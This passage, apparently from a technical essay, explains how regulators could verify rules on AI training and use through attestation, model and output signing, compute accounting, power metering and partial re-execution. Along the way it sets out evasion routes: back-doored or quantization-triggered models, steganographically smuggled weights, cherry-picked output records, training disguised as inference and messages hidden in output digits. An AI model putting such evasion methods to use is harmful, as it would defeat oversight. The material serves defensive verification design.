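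The big loss with Qwen3-8B came instead from copying each new token back to the processor. Standard software does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in protected mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. Moving the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss. *The Serialized Bridge* also found that software changes recovered most of the losses on Blackwell. Without those changes, throughput fell by 26% in one test, and the time to load a model increased 34-fold.

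Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. This matters most in training, where the GPUs constantly exchange results. At the rate in the table, a company training on 10,000 protected chips would lose computing power equal to about 1,170 of them. But that rate comes from eight GPUs in one server, while the largest training runs use many thousands of servers. Protected mode blocks the usual direct path between a GPU's memory and the network card, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. The slowdown could therefore be considerably larger for the training runs that governments care most about.

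### What a matching measurement leaves open

A matching measurement shows that the machine started with a particular set of bytes, but not that those bytes are free of bugs or back doors. If the approved software contains a back door, the processor will sign the software's correct hash and every check above will pass. An attacker who exploits a bug after start-up also leaves the launch measurement unchanged, so hourly attestations would not reveal the break-in.

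Someone therefore has to examine the software's source code, but the machine measures the compiled program. To connect the two, the regulator needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same bytes. This is hard to achieve because a timestamp in the program, a slightly different library version or a compiler with inconsistent output will change the hash. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this for WhatsApp but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

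The reference values also need a trustworthy source. If the company supplies its own list, a match shows only that the server ran what the company says it should run. A regulator could instead build the approved software and calculate the hashes itself, but it would have to do so again after every security patch. AMD's design offers a shortcut in which someone signs the expected measurement in advance, the processor will not start anything else, and the verifier checks who signed. For AI rules, the signer would have to be the regulator or a body it trusts.

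Meta uses a public log, which an outside company currently keeps. WhatsApp connects only to servers whose measurements match software in the log, so Meta could not use a malicious version without its hash appearing there, where researchers might notice it.

Verifiers mostly depend on values published by manufacturers to check the firmware inside the chips. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes only the TPM values that stay the same across machines. Where a manufacturer keeps the source code secret, outsiders cannot rebuild the firmware, and a match with the published value shows only that the chip is running what its manufacturer released.

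## Signing model weights, model outputs and photographs

An attested server can check a model's hash before loading the model, if someone has published the correct hash. Developers can publish it by signing the model at release. The server can then sign a record of each output, using the hash to identify the model. Some cameras and phones already sign the photographs they take, though one photographer has gotten a camera to sign a fake photograph.

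### Model weights

A large model usually comes as a folder of files. Most hold the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Others hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

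OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), avoids this problem by covering the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. The signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Each entry in the manifest pairs a file's path with its hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

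To check a model that comes in 30 files, a customer hashes all 30, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and checks the signature on the manifest. If someone has changed one byte of a file, that file's hash won't match, so the customer can see which file is wrong. If they have also edited the manifest to match, the signature check will fail. The signature is in a separate file, so developers can sign a model in any format without repackaging it.

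The format lets a company sign with a certificate from its own certificate authority, a bare key pair, or a self-signed certificate, in which the key's owner vouches for the key. A self-signed certificate is useful only to someone who already knows the key.

The default is Sigstore, a public signing service that spares developers from having to guard a long-term private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process that works roughly like this:

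1. The signing software obtains a token that proves the identity of a developer or an automated training system.
2. The software makes a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority issues a key certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
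5. The software adds the signature and the certificate to a public transparency log, and gets back a proof that the log contains them.

A thief who breaks into the developer's computers a month later will find no signing key. The certificate will have expired by then, but customers can still check the model's signature, because the log shows that it existed while the certificate was valid.

A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but not edit. Its main purpose here is to expose rogue insiders. Suppose a company releases 12 models in a year but finds 13 entries under its name. Either an insider or someone who took over the company's account must have signed the extra one. The log can't prevent this, and it helps only if somebody at the company reads it. The log's operator could also show the company one version of the list and customers another. Outsiders have to compare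 the versions they receive to catch this.

Nvidia uses the OpenSSF format to sign every model in its NGC Catalog, a download site for AI software, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. It signs each new version as part of the publishing process. Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group's paper on model signing, includes a section on Nvidia's experience. People from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat contributed to the format, but those companies don't necessarily sign every model they release.

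Customers also have to check the signatures. Nvidia's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but checking the signature is a separate step. A checksum catches a damaged download, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can replace both the files and the checksums.

### What a signed model leaves open

A valid signature on a model doesn't show how the developer trained it or how it behaves. If someone planted a back door through the training data, the developer will sign the compromised model and every customer's signature check will pass.

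Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. This version expired on 2 October 2026.

The chain starts with a signed Merkle root covering a hash of every training document. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest. But a regulator usually worries about documents that should not have been there, and a developer could leave those off the list. The record also includes the developer's own unchecked claims about whether it had licences for all the data and how many documents a screening test flagged as poisoned.

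Compressed copies of a model are also hard to authenticate. Compression rounds the weights, which changes the hash, so the original signature does not cover the copy even if the developer made it honestly. Sharif suggests a signed record that lists both hashes and the size of the rounding errors in each layer, so that verifiers can reject copies with unusually large errors. This would catch crude tampering, but it might miss another attack Sharif describes, in which a model looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once compressed. An attacker could design the original so that ordinary rounding triggers the bad behaviour, leaving errors of normal size.

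### What an output record needs

Signing the weights does not show that a company used them to answer a question. To show that, the server has to sign a record of each output. In March 2026 Sharif wrote that no system in production signed outputs in a way that tied an answer to a specific model version and its training data.

Someone who wants to check the medical file months later needs at least these fields in the signed record:

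| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The company can claim that any model wrote the answer |
| Hash of the prompt | The company can present the answer as a reply to a different question |
| Hash of the output | Anyone can replace the answer, because the signature does not cover it |
| Sampling settings and seed | The verifier cannot repeat the job and expect the same answer |
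| Challenge or trusted time | The company can pass off an old record as a new one |
| Sequence number | The company can leave out records without creating a visible gap |

The hash of the weights is useful only if everyone calculates it the same way. Sharif's draft allows two methods, one hash over all the weights or a Merkle tree with one entry per layer, and they give different results for the same model. The record therefore has to state the method, or a regulator could mistake an approved model for an unknown one.

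The prompt's hash should cover the model's entire input, because companies often add hidden instructions before a user's question. An instruction such as "never mention side effects" could change a medical answer. Short prompts are also easy to guess from their hashes, so the signer should hash the prompt together with a secret random number.

Sampling settings matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. A verifier who has both can re-run the job and compare the answers. Sharif's ten-field record contains neither, so if a verifier got a different answer, the company could attribute the difference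 to chance.

A company could also run a model many times and submit only a favorable record. Suppose a regulator tests whether a model will help someone make a poison, and the model gives a dangerous answer 90% of the time. If the company asks the question 40 times, it has a 98.5% chance of getting at least one safe answer, and it can submit only that record. Every field in the record would be accurate. If the records had sequence numbers, the regulator would see that 39 others exist and could ask for them. It would be better for the regulator to choose the seed, because the company would then have no other answers to pick from.

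The numbering restarts when a server makes a new output key, so the regulator also needs a list of all the keys. Otherwise the company could make its 39 failed attempts on a server the regulator doesn't know about.

A challenge from the regulator sets the earliest time at which the server could have made the record, and an outside timestamp sets the latest. In Sharif's design, the server includes a number unique to each request, and the customer checks that it has not appeared before. This helps the customer spot repeats, but a regulator seeing the record for the first time cannot use the number to tell how old the record is, because the server could have chosen it long ago.

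Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. The signature in Sharif's draft covers the complete answer and arrives at the end, so a customer who disconnects early has no signature to check. The draft also lets a server sign the pieces as it sends them.

### Company servers and attested chips

An ordinary company server can sign all of these fields with a key that the company controls. The company then can't deny having sent the answer, which is useful in a contract dispute. Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E already work this way, automatically attaching signed data that marks their pictures as synthetic (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

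A company could serve a cheap model but sign the hash of an expensive one, and customers might never be able to prove the deception.

With an attested chip, approved software hashes the weights it loads, then signs with a key that the hardware has tied to that software. To lie about the model, the company would have to extract a key, defeat the hardware or find a bug in the approved software, so the record is much stronger evidence against the company itself.

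Sharif's design falls between the two. Each deployment's record has a place for a hardware attestation, but the full nine-step verification procedure checks only signatures and hashes, and the keys lead back to the company's own root key. A regulator would have to add a check of the attestation and make sure it covers the key that signs the outputs.

Other details make the draft unsuitable for long-term records. It specifies ECDSA on the P-256 curve and leaves post-quantum signatures to later versions. A company would remove an old public key from its published list after a grace period of about 30 days, then keep it in a private archive. A regulator who wanted to check a two-year-old record would have to ask the company for the key, so saving the key and its certificates with the record would be safer.

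Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that runs AI models on servers with attestation. Apple lists the servers' software in a public log, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. This protects users from a rogue administrator or a secretly modified server. But Apple also designs the chips and certifies their keys, so a regulator checking Apple would still rely on Apple's hardware.

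Zero-knowledge proofs of inference could make it unnecessary to trust hardware. The company commits to a model and then proves mathematically that this model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. Balan and colleagues review such methods and note that AI training and inference take a lot of computation. When they wrote, nobody had built a system that could prove every step from the training data to the answer.

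### One signature for a million outputs

A busy server may produce thousands of answers a second, and its signing chip may be too slow to sign each one. A Merkle tree lets the chip sign a whole batch with one signature, and each customer can still check a single answer.

For example, eight records numbered 0 to 7 have hashes h0 to h7. Repeatedly hashing these in pairs gives four hashes, then two, then the root, which the chip signs.

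The customer with record 5 needs three more hashes to check it, which are h4, the hash of the pair 6 and 7, and the hash that covers records 0 to 3. The check goes as follows:

1. Hash record 5 to get h5.
2. Hash h4 and h5 together.
3. Hash the result together with the hash for records 6 and 7.
4. Hash the one for records 0 to 3 together with that result, which should give the root.
5. Check the signature on the root.

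A forger would need to find two inputs with the same hash to pass off a different record as number 5. The method in Sharif's draft also puts one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can present a pair of hashes as a record.

Each doubling of the batch adds one hash to each proof. In a batch of 1,048,576 (2^20) outputs, each proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total. The table compares this with signing every output separately, using ML-DSA-87 in both cases.

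| | Sign every output | Sign one root |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures the chip makes | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Signature data for the whole batch | 4.9 gigabytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Evidence for one customer | 4,627 bytes | 5,267 bytes |

The tree mainly saves time on the chip. A regulator that keeps the whole batch does not need to store any proofs, because it can rebuild the tree from the records. An individual customer gets slightly more data than before, since the proof is sent along with the signature. With Ed25519, the evidence for one output would grow from 64 bytes to 704.

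Building the tree takes about 2.1 million hash calculations, roughly half of them for the records themselves. An ordinary processor can do this in seconds if the records are short.

Large batches delay the signature. At 1,000 outputs a second, a batch of this size takes about 17 minutes to fill, and until the chip signs the root, the company could restart the server and discard the records. With batches of 1,024, customers would wait about a second and get proofs of 320 bytes. A server could also sign each output immediately with Ed25519 and use the tree for a second, longer-lasting signature.

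Each proof includes the hash of a neighbouring record, which may belong to another customer. The secret random number in each record prevents customers from guessing each other's prompts from these hashes.

### Cameras that sign photographs

Camera makers face much the same problem as the designers of AI servers, since both need a machine to authenticate its own output even though its owner may want to deceive people. Most camera makers use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera adds a manifest to the photo, containing a hash of the image and details such as the time and the type of camera, and signs the manifest.

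Balan and colleagues explain that cropping or resizing a photograph breaks the camera's signature, because the hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA can record the change and sign the new version. Anyone who relies on that version has to trust the editing software as well as the camera.

Even an unedited photo can contain wrong information, such as the time it was taken. Canon began offering photo signing to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, initially with two camera models. The signed capture time comes from the camera's internal clock, which Canon warns may be wrong, so its system also obtains timestamps from outside authorities.

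A machine can put a valid signature on a false claim, as happened with Nikon's Z6III camera. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let photographers load a certificate onto the camera and sign their pictures. Nikon (2025) announced that users could then prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera. Nine days after the release, the company suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports.

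Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that one of the Nikon Z6 III's shooting modes could make the camera sign images from elsewhere. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes this as bypassing the authenticity check. The camera's own software sent the wrong data for signing, so Horshack did not need to steal the private key or forge a signature.

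Nikon revoked all the certificates it had distributed and told users that their signed photos no longer counted as proof of origin. Honest photographers also lost their proof, because the flaw had existed since the launch, so no signatures predated it, and no one could tell real photos from fake ones by their signatures.

The fake pug could still pass verification. PetaPixel reported Horshack's finding that common checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. A camera could also keep signing while offline. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that a camera will keep showing a revoked certificate as valid until it reconnects to Nikon's service. In May 2026, DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* reported that Nikon was still working on its C2PA functions.

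Apple (2026) introduced a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the main camera's sensor signs every pixel it captures, before the camera's software can change the picture. Gregory (2026) explains the process in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* Each sensor makes its own private key in the factory and never releases it. When the owner takes a picture in this mode, the sensor signs the raw data together with the earliest time it could have captured them. The phone's security chip signs other details, such as zoom and exposure, and a later timestamp sets the latest possible capture time.

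If the owner wants a viewable picture, the phone sends the data to Apple's attested servers. They check that the sensor and the phone belong together, turn the raw data into an image, and sign it with Apple's key. An AI model also checks whether the data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. If a camera's photos drift too far from what its sensor should produce, Apple can revoke all of that camera's images.

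An AI server has no close equivalent of the camera sensor, because its work is split between components. The processor handles the prompt and the sampling, while the GPUs hold the weights and do most of the calculation. Software therefore has to assemble the record, and a bug in that software could lead to the same kind of failure as Nikon's.

A sensor's signature also does not show whether the scene was real. If someone photographs a fake picture on a screen, the sensor will sign the resulting photo. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud check looks for this. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that Sony's Camera Verify, which opened to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, tests whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject.

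### A new key for every picture

If a phone signed all its photos with one key, anyone could link them by comparing public keys. A protester might post a picture anonymously and a holiday photo under a real name, and the police could tell that both came from the same phone.

Google's Pixel 10 prevents this by using a new key and certificate for every image. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the phone's security chip generates and stores the keys. Before certifying a key, Google's certificate authority checks an attestation that the request comes from the genuine camera app on a genuine, securely started device. The user does not have to log in. Two photos from the same phone have different public keys, so outsiders cannot use the keys to link them.

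Google also promises that even Google cannot link the photos. This depends partly on its certificate authority following a policy of not logging internet addresses or similar information. Outsiders cannot verify that it follows the policy.

Apple protects privacy differently, by putting the same final signature on every reference image. A shared picture does not reveal which sensor took it, but Apple can still revoke the images from one faulty or compromised sensor. Finding all the other pictures from a compromised phone seems harder with Google's approach, because Google designed it to keep them unconnected.

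Unlike the protester, governments checking AI chips want to be able to link signatures, so a new, unlinkable key for every output would not work for them. A company could still protect its customers' privacy by leaving their names out of the records and storing hashes instead of prompts.

### Why a missing signature proves nothing

Most photographs have no signature. Many cameras cannot make one, and on others the owner has to turn the feature on or pay for it. Sony charges US customers $24.99 a year for the licence. Social media platforms may also strip the signed data when someone uploads a picture.

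Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 photos, of which 1,000 are fakes, and no fake has a valid signature. If 2% of the genuine photos are signed, the unsigned photos include 8,820 genuine ones and 1,000 fakes. An unsigned photo then has a 10.2% chance of being fake, compared with 10% for a photo picked from the full set, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 95% of the genuine photos were signed, only 450 genuine ones would be unsigned, and the chance that an unsigned photo is fake would rise to 69%.

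Labelling some AI-generated images can lead people to assume that unlabelled images are real, which Lynch and Hanna describe as the "implied truth effect". Google therefore wants to separate media that come with proof of how they were made from media that don't, without treating the second group as either real or fake.

The same applies to text from an AI model. Anyone can copy an answer without its signed record, so an unsigned answer might come from the approved model, another model or a person. A company can produce the record to claim an answer, or withhold it to disown one. A regulator can change this inside a data centre by requiring every covered server to sign all its work and number the records, so that the company has to explain any missing record.

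## Using signed records to check rules on AI training and use

Signed records could also help governments check rules about how companies train models. Later proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which covers how inspectors could detect a forbidden training run from traces on the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Governments have no such check today. The training limits in US and EU rules rely on figures that companies report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

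Shavit's plan has three parts. The firmware on each chip occasionally hashes a snapshot of the model weights in memory, and the chip stores the hash permanently or signs it with its private key. In the data centre, the company keeps a transcript of every training run, detailed enough to show how the weights in each snapshot came about. Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can train on a large stock of unmonitored ones.

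An inspector then collects hashes from randomly chosen chips and asks the company to match each one to a transcript. Suppose a forbidden run used 1,000 of a company's 10,000 chips and left a snapshot on each. An inspector who examines 44 chips has a 99% chance of picking at least one that was used in the forbidden run. If that happens, the company will have to explain a hash that matches none of its declared runs. A computing cluster that both sides trust can re-run parts of the training and compare the hashes, so the inspector does not need to see the weights.

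A snapshot's hash commits the company to a set of weights but doesn't show where they came from. Most of the proof therefore depends on the transcript, which a company might invent. Snapshots also show very little about how a company uses a finished model, since the weights are the same whether the model is answering medical questions or designing a weapon.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues describe a fuller record called a workload certificate, a statement about a training or inference job signed by the chip or server that ran it. The scheme assumes that secure boot ensures that trusted system software loads and manages the company's programs on every machine. A job can then go through four steps.

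1. The company declares whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' requests. It declares the code simply by loading it.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and against the data that move through the machine.
3. The system software logs what the job used and signs the log.
4. The verifier later tests the logged models and data in a TEE or on a trusted cluster, and learns only the results.

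The second step is meant to prevent a machine from signing whatever model name the company types in. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine the corrections that each has calculated for the weights. If those corrections are to different weights from the ones the company declared, the declaration is false. The software can also check that the code is laid out like training code, with one function that measures the model's error, another that calculates how each weight should change, and a third that makes the change.

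Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably when the company writes its code to mislead the checker. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

The system software could also run the verifier's tests while the job is on the cluster. But a signed log allows for tests that nobody has thought of yet, so a company that fools the current tests could still be caught later, provided that somebody has kept the data. Either way, the verifier might receive only a few bits per test, such as a pass or a fail, to limit what it learns about the company's secrets.

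Some work on AI chips involves no AI model. A weather simulation, for example, has no weights to declare, so its owner would have to run it on other chips or agree on a separate way to check it.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Recording only what enters and leaves a data centre would be simpler, but a company can disguise both the training data going in and the finished model coming out.

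A company could bring a forbidden 140-gigabyte model into a data centre by hiding it in photographs. An uncompressed 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million colour values, and changing the last bit of each makes no visible difference. One photograph can carry 4.5 megabytes of hidden data this way, so about 31,000 photographs can carry the whole model. If the company encrypts the model first, the hidden bits look like camera noise. A program inside the data centre then reassembles the model, while the verifier's records list an ordinary collection of pictures. The company can take a newly trained model out in the same way. A cluster can also generate its own training data, which then never cross the boundary.

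This is why the system software has to examine what the machines do during the job. Even then, a company could connect monitored chips to unmonitored ones. An unmonitored GPU could exchange unlogged data, or an unmonitored processor could send unlogged instructions to a monitored GPU.

The monitored chips therefore have to check the chips they are connected to. Before working with another chip, each could require the separate certificate, signed by the verifier, that also helps to expose phantom chips. Alternatively, the main processor could list every chip's identity in the workload certificate, so that the verifier would notice if a chip were added or left out. If the chips were checked only at the start, the company could swap one later. To prevent that, the chips could encrypt their connections or challenge each other from time to time, and tamper-evident cameras could monitor the equipment.

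### Jobs without a certificate

A company could still run a forbidden job and delete its certificate, or remove the trusted system software for a day so that the job never gets one. In both cases, every signature the verifier received would still be valid.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose withheld certificates. One is for the chip to keep a count that can only go up, for example by blowing a fuse for each certificate it starts. When the verifier sends a challenge, the chip signs the challenge together with the count. If the count is 412 and the company has handed over 409 certificates, three are missing. The count has to include unfinished certificates, or the company could hide a job by never letting the job finish.

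A chip that never loses power could instead keep its certificates in ordinary memory. To check that the power stayed on, the verifier sends the chip an encrypted password at start-up and asks for it back later. A chip that has restarted will have lost it. This seems fragile, since a data centre that follows the rules also has power cuts and repairs. A third option is a licence that lapses, so that a chip loses some of its functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

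None of this catches a job that ran while the system software was absent, because that software does the counting. To catch such jobs, Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The counter has to be large, because at 2 billion cycles a second a 32-bit counter would return to zero in about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last almost 300 years. The verifier could also demand attestations at random times and require a quick reply, but this may not be possible at a site that keeps its machines disconnected for security.

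All these remedies rely on the chip, so someone who defeats its security may defeat them all at once. Compute accounting can also use facts from outside the chip, such as how many chips there are and how long they ran.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the verifier adds up the computing that a company's declared jobs used and compares the total with what its chips could have done. Here is a month's account for a data centre with 10,000 chips.

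| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips for 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Certified training | 5,000,000 |
| Certified inference | 1,900,000 |
| Certified tests and other jobs | 156,000 |
| Total certified | 7,056,000 |
| Not accounted for | 144,000 |

The missing 144,000 chip-hours equal 200 chips running all month. Some of that time will have gone to repairs and idling, but the verifier has to consider that all of it may have gone to a secret job.

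An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the company could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in the missing time, or one-fiftieth of the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Training one model of that size would take about four years of such gaps at this data centre, but a company with 50 similar data centres might do it in a month. The verifier should therefore add up the gaps across sites and over time.

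The account is only as good as its entries. If the chips time their own jobs, the company might run them faster than their rated speed and get more work out of each hour. If the verifier does not trust the chips to time jobs, it has to estimate the hours from the work that the company declares:

chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. It is hard to estimate, and Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. A training run of 2 × 10^24 operations on H100s takes 1.39 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 1.11 million at 50%. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest company manages only 40%, the company cannot account for 278,000 chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 40% and a company secretly reaches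 50%, the company can use those 278,000 chip-hours for a hidden job. Baker and colleagues would rather assume high efficiency and help honest companies achieve it, perhaps with compensation.

A company could also inflate the work it declares. It might submit the same job twice, or add pointless calculations to its code and then not run them. It might also claim that a large model wrote some answers when it had actually predicted them using less computation. The verifier can search for duplicates and ask for the intermediate values the large model would have produced. The pointless calculations seem hardest to catch, because someone has to work out from the code that they were unnecessary.

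### What an electricity meter can add

A meter on the power supply gives the verifier a measurement that does not pass through the company's chips. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much hidden computing such a meter could miss.

The difficulty is that an operation does not use a fixed amount of energy. The amount depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the company controls. Suppose a declared job uses half of a machine's capacity, and each operation could legitimately use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy. The company runs the job at 1.0, but the verifier has to accept a total based on 1.4, which leaves 0.4 units per declared operation for hidden work. If each hidden operation uses 0.8 units, the company can run one for every two declared operations, or a quarter of the machine's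 capacity.

On Nvidia A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues found that a cheat could hide work worth at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity, with an upper limit of 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. With extra restrictions and the right to re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. That would still equal 590 chips in a 10,000-chip data centre, nearly three times the gap in the account above.

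Measuring how the current supplied to a GPU changes from moment to moment may reveal what kind of job is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports such measurements for an Nvidia H200, including episodes of training hidden among declared inference. Any method that compares the current with a reference recording must also protect that recording, because anyone who could alter it might make a forbidden job look normal.

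A state could also disguise its training as inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which training normally uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. Slowing the training to 20% would make it resemble inference but take twice as long, a delay that a determined state might accept. So I would not want a treaty to depend on sensors alone.

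### Running a sample again

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really took place, which a power meter cannot confirm. The most direct check is to repeat some of the work, which Baker and colleagues call partial re-execution. During training, developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A verifier can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and see whether the result matches the second. For inference, the verifier can rerun some prompts through the declared model.

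If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier re-runs n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

As with the spot checks of a chip registry, f = 0.1% and n = 3,000 give about a 95% chance of detection. The total number of records hardly affects this chance. If a company had 3 million records of similar size, the checks would take a thousandth of the computing it originally used. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to recorded network traffic and calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance.

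The formula is less reassuring when a company needs only one false record to cheat. It could join the first half of one training run to the second half of another and present them as one run. Every step would pass a check except the one where the halves meet. With 100,000 steps, 3,000 random checks have a 3% chance of including that step. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding a test that takes little compute and covers every step, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

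A match can also be misleading. The company might submit "training" code that copies finished weights from a data file, so the verifier would get the same weights by running it. Or it might construct data that push the model from one invented checkpoint to the next. To make this harder, the verifier can require the starting weights and the order of the data to be random in a way the company cannot control. It can also test whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that supposedly came just before it, as real models do. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. Random ordering also doesn't work when the model generates its own training data as it learns.

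Re-running a job requires the original data, and people may not want a company to keep their medical questions for years. The company could keep a small random sample, but if it draws the sample itself, it may be able to keep false records out. For example, the rule might be to keep every record whose hash starts with ten zeros in binary, or about one in 1,000. If a false record falls into the sample, the company can change an insignificant detail and hash the record again, so that the rule no longer selects it. It is safer for the company to send the verifier all the hashes first and for the verifier to choose which records the company must keep. The verifier cannot read the records from their hashes, and the company can delete the records that were not chosen.

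### When honest results do not match

Re-running a job on a different computer often gives a slightly different answer, even if everyone is honest. Computers round as they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between computers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

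A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling together. Different orders can give slightly different totals. These differences can make a language model choose a different word when it is given the same prompt again, after which the two answers may have little in common. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that in training, the differences can build up over a whole run and lead to different weights.

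The verifier could accept results that are close enough. According to *DiFR* (2025), statistical comparison will remain necessary where providers use different GPUs and software. But any tolerance gives a cheater some room, for example to hide messages in the digits that nobody can check.

The alternative is to reproduce the conditions exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference system that gave identical results in every test on the same type of GPU, including on different servers. No results matched between an A100 and an H100. The developers also traced some differences to faulty memory, and these differences went away when they made sure error correction was on.

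Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that reproducing a model's output bit for bit does not take special software. Two widely used programs for running models gave the same bits every time if the GPU type, the software versions, the number format, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of these conditions rarely change, so a signed output record would mainly need to add the batch size for each step.

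Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of their results. With it, a verifier might not need the same GPUs as the company. Most tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, though one covered a full pass through the model.

Checking for exact matches can expose hidden requests. If a company adds a secret request to a batch, the batch size changes, and the resulting rounding differences usually change the last digits of the visible answers. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when a model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. In those cases, a match would not rule out a hidden request.

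### One data centre commits, another tests

Re-running jobs and testing models both require someone to reveal data. A company will not want to send its weights to a regulator, and a regulator will not want to run its secret tests on the company's machines. Harack and colleagues propose using two data centres. The first belongs to the prover and does the actual work. The parties jointly build, maintain and guard the second on neutral ground, and use it only for verification.

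1. Both sides inspect the hardware at both sites, and sensors then watch for tampering.
2. The prover runs its jobs. As it does so, its data centre produces commitments to the code, the inputs and the outputs, and the verifier receives them.
3. At a time of its choosing, the prover sends the original data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
4. Machines there check the data against the commitments.
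5. They run the verifier's tests on the data. The verifier does not see the data, and the prover does not see the tests.
6. Both sides receive the results.

The fourth step exposes a prover that trained a forbidden model but submits a harmless one, and if the prover submits the real model, the fifth step should expose what is wrong with it. Because the tests examine the data themselves, they can check much more detailed rules than a power meter could.

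The prover's data centre could make the commitments with the TEEs in existing chips or with network equipment that hashes the traffic between machines. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate kinds of hardware.

Choosing when to reveal the data helps the prover protect its secrets, but it might let a company use a dangerous model for months before anyone tests it. In a variation that would prevent this, the prover's hardware encrypts each new model with keys from both sides, and the verifier releases its key only after the model has passed. This gives the verifier considerable power, because if the agreement collapsed during a dispute, the prover would lose access to the model and have to retrain it.

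The scheme works only for rules that software can check. It also has trouble with models that use the internet or other outside tools, because data can then enter and leave in ways that the commitments do not cover. Many AI agents now use such tools, so this gap is large. Even without them, a prover could hide information in the last digits of ordinary outputs.

### What exists by late 2026

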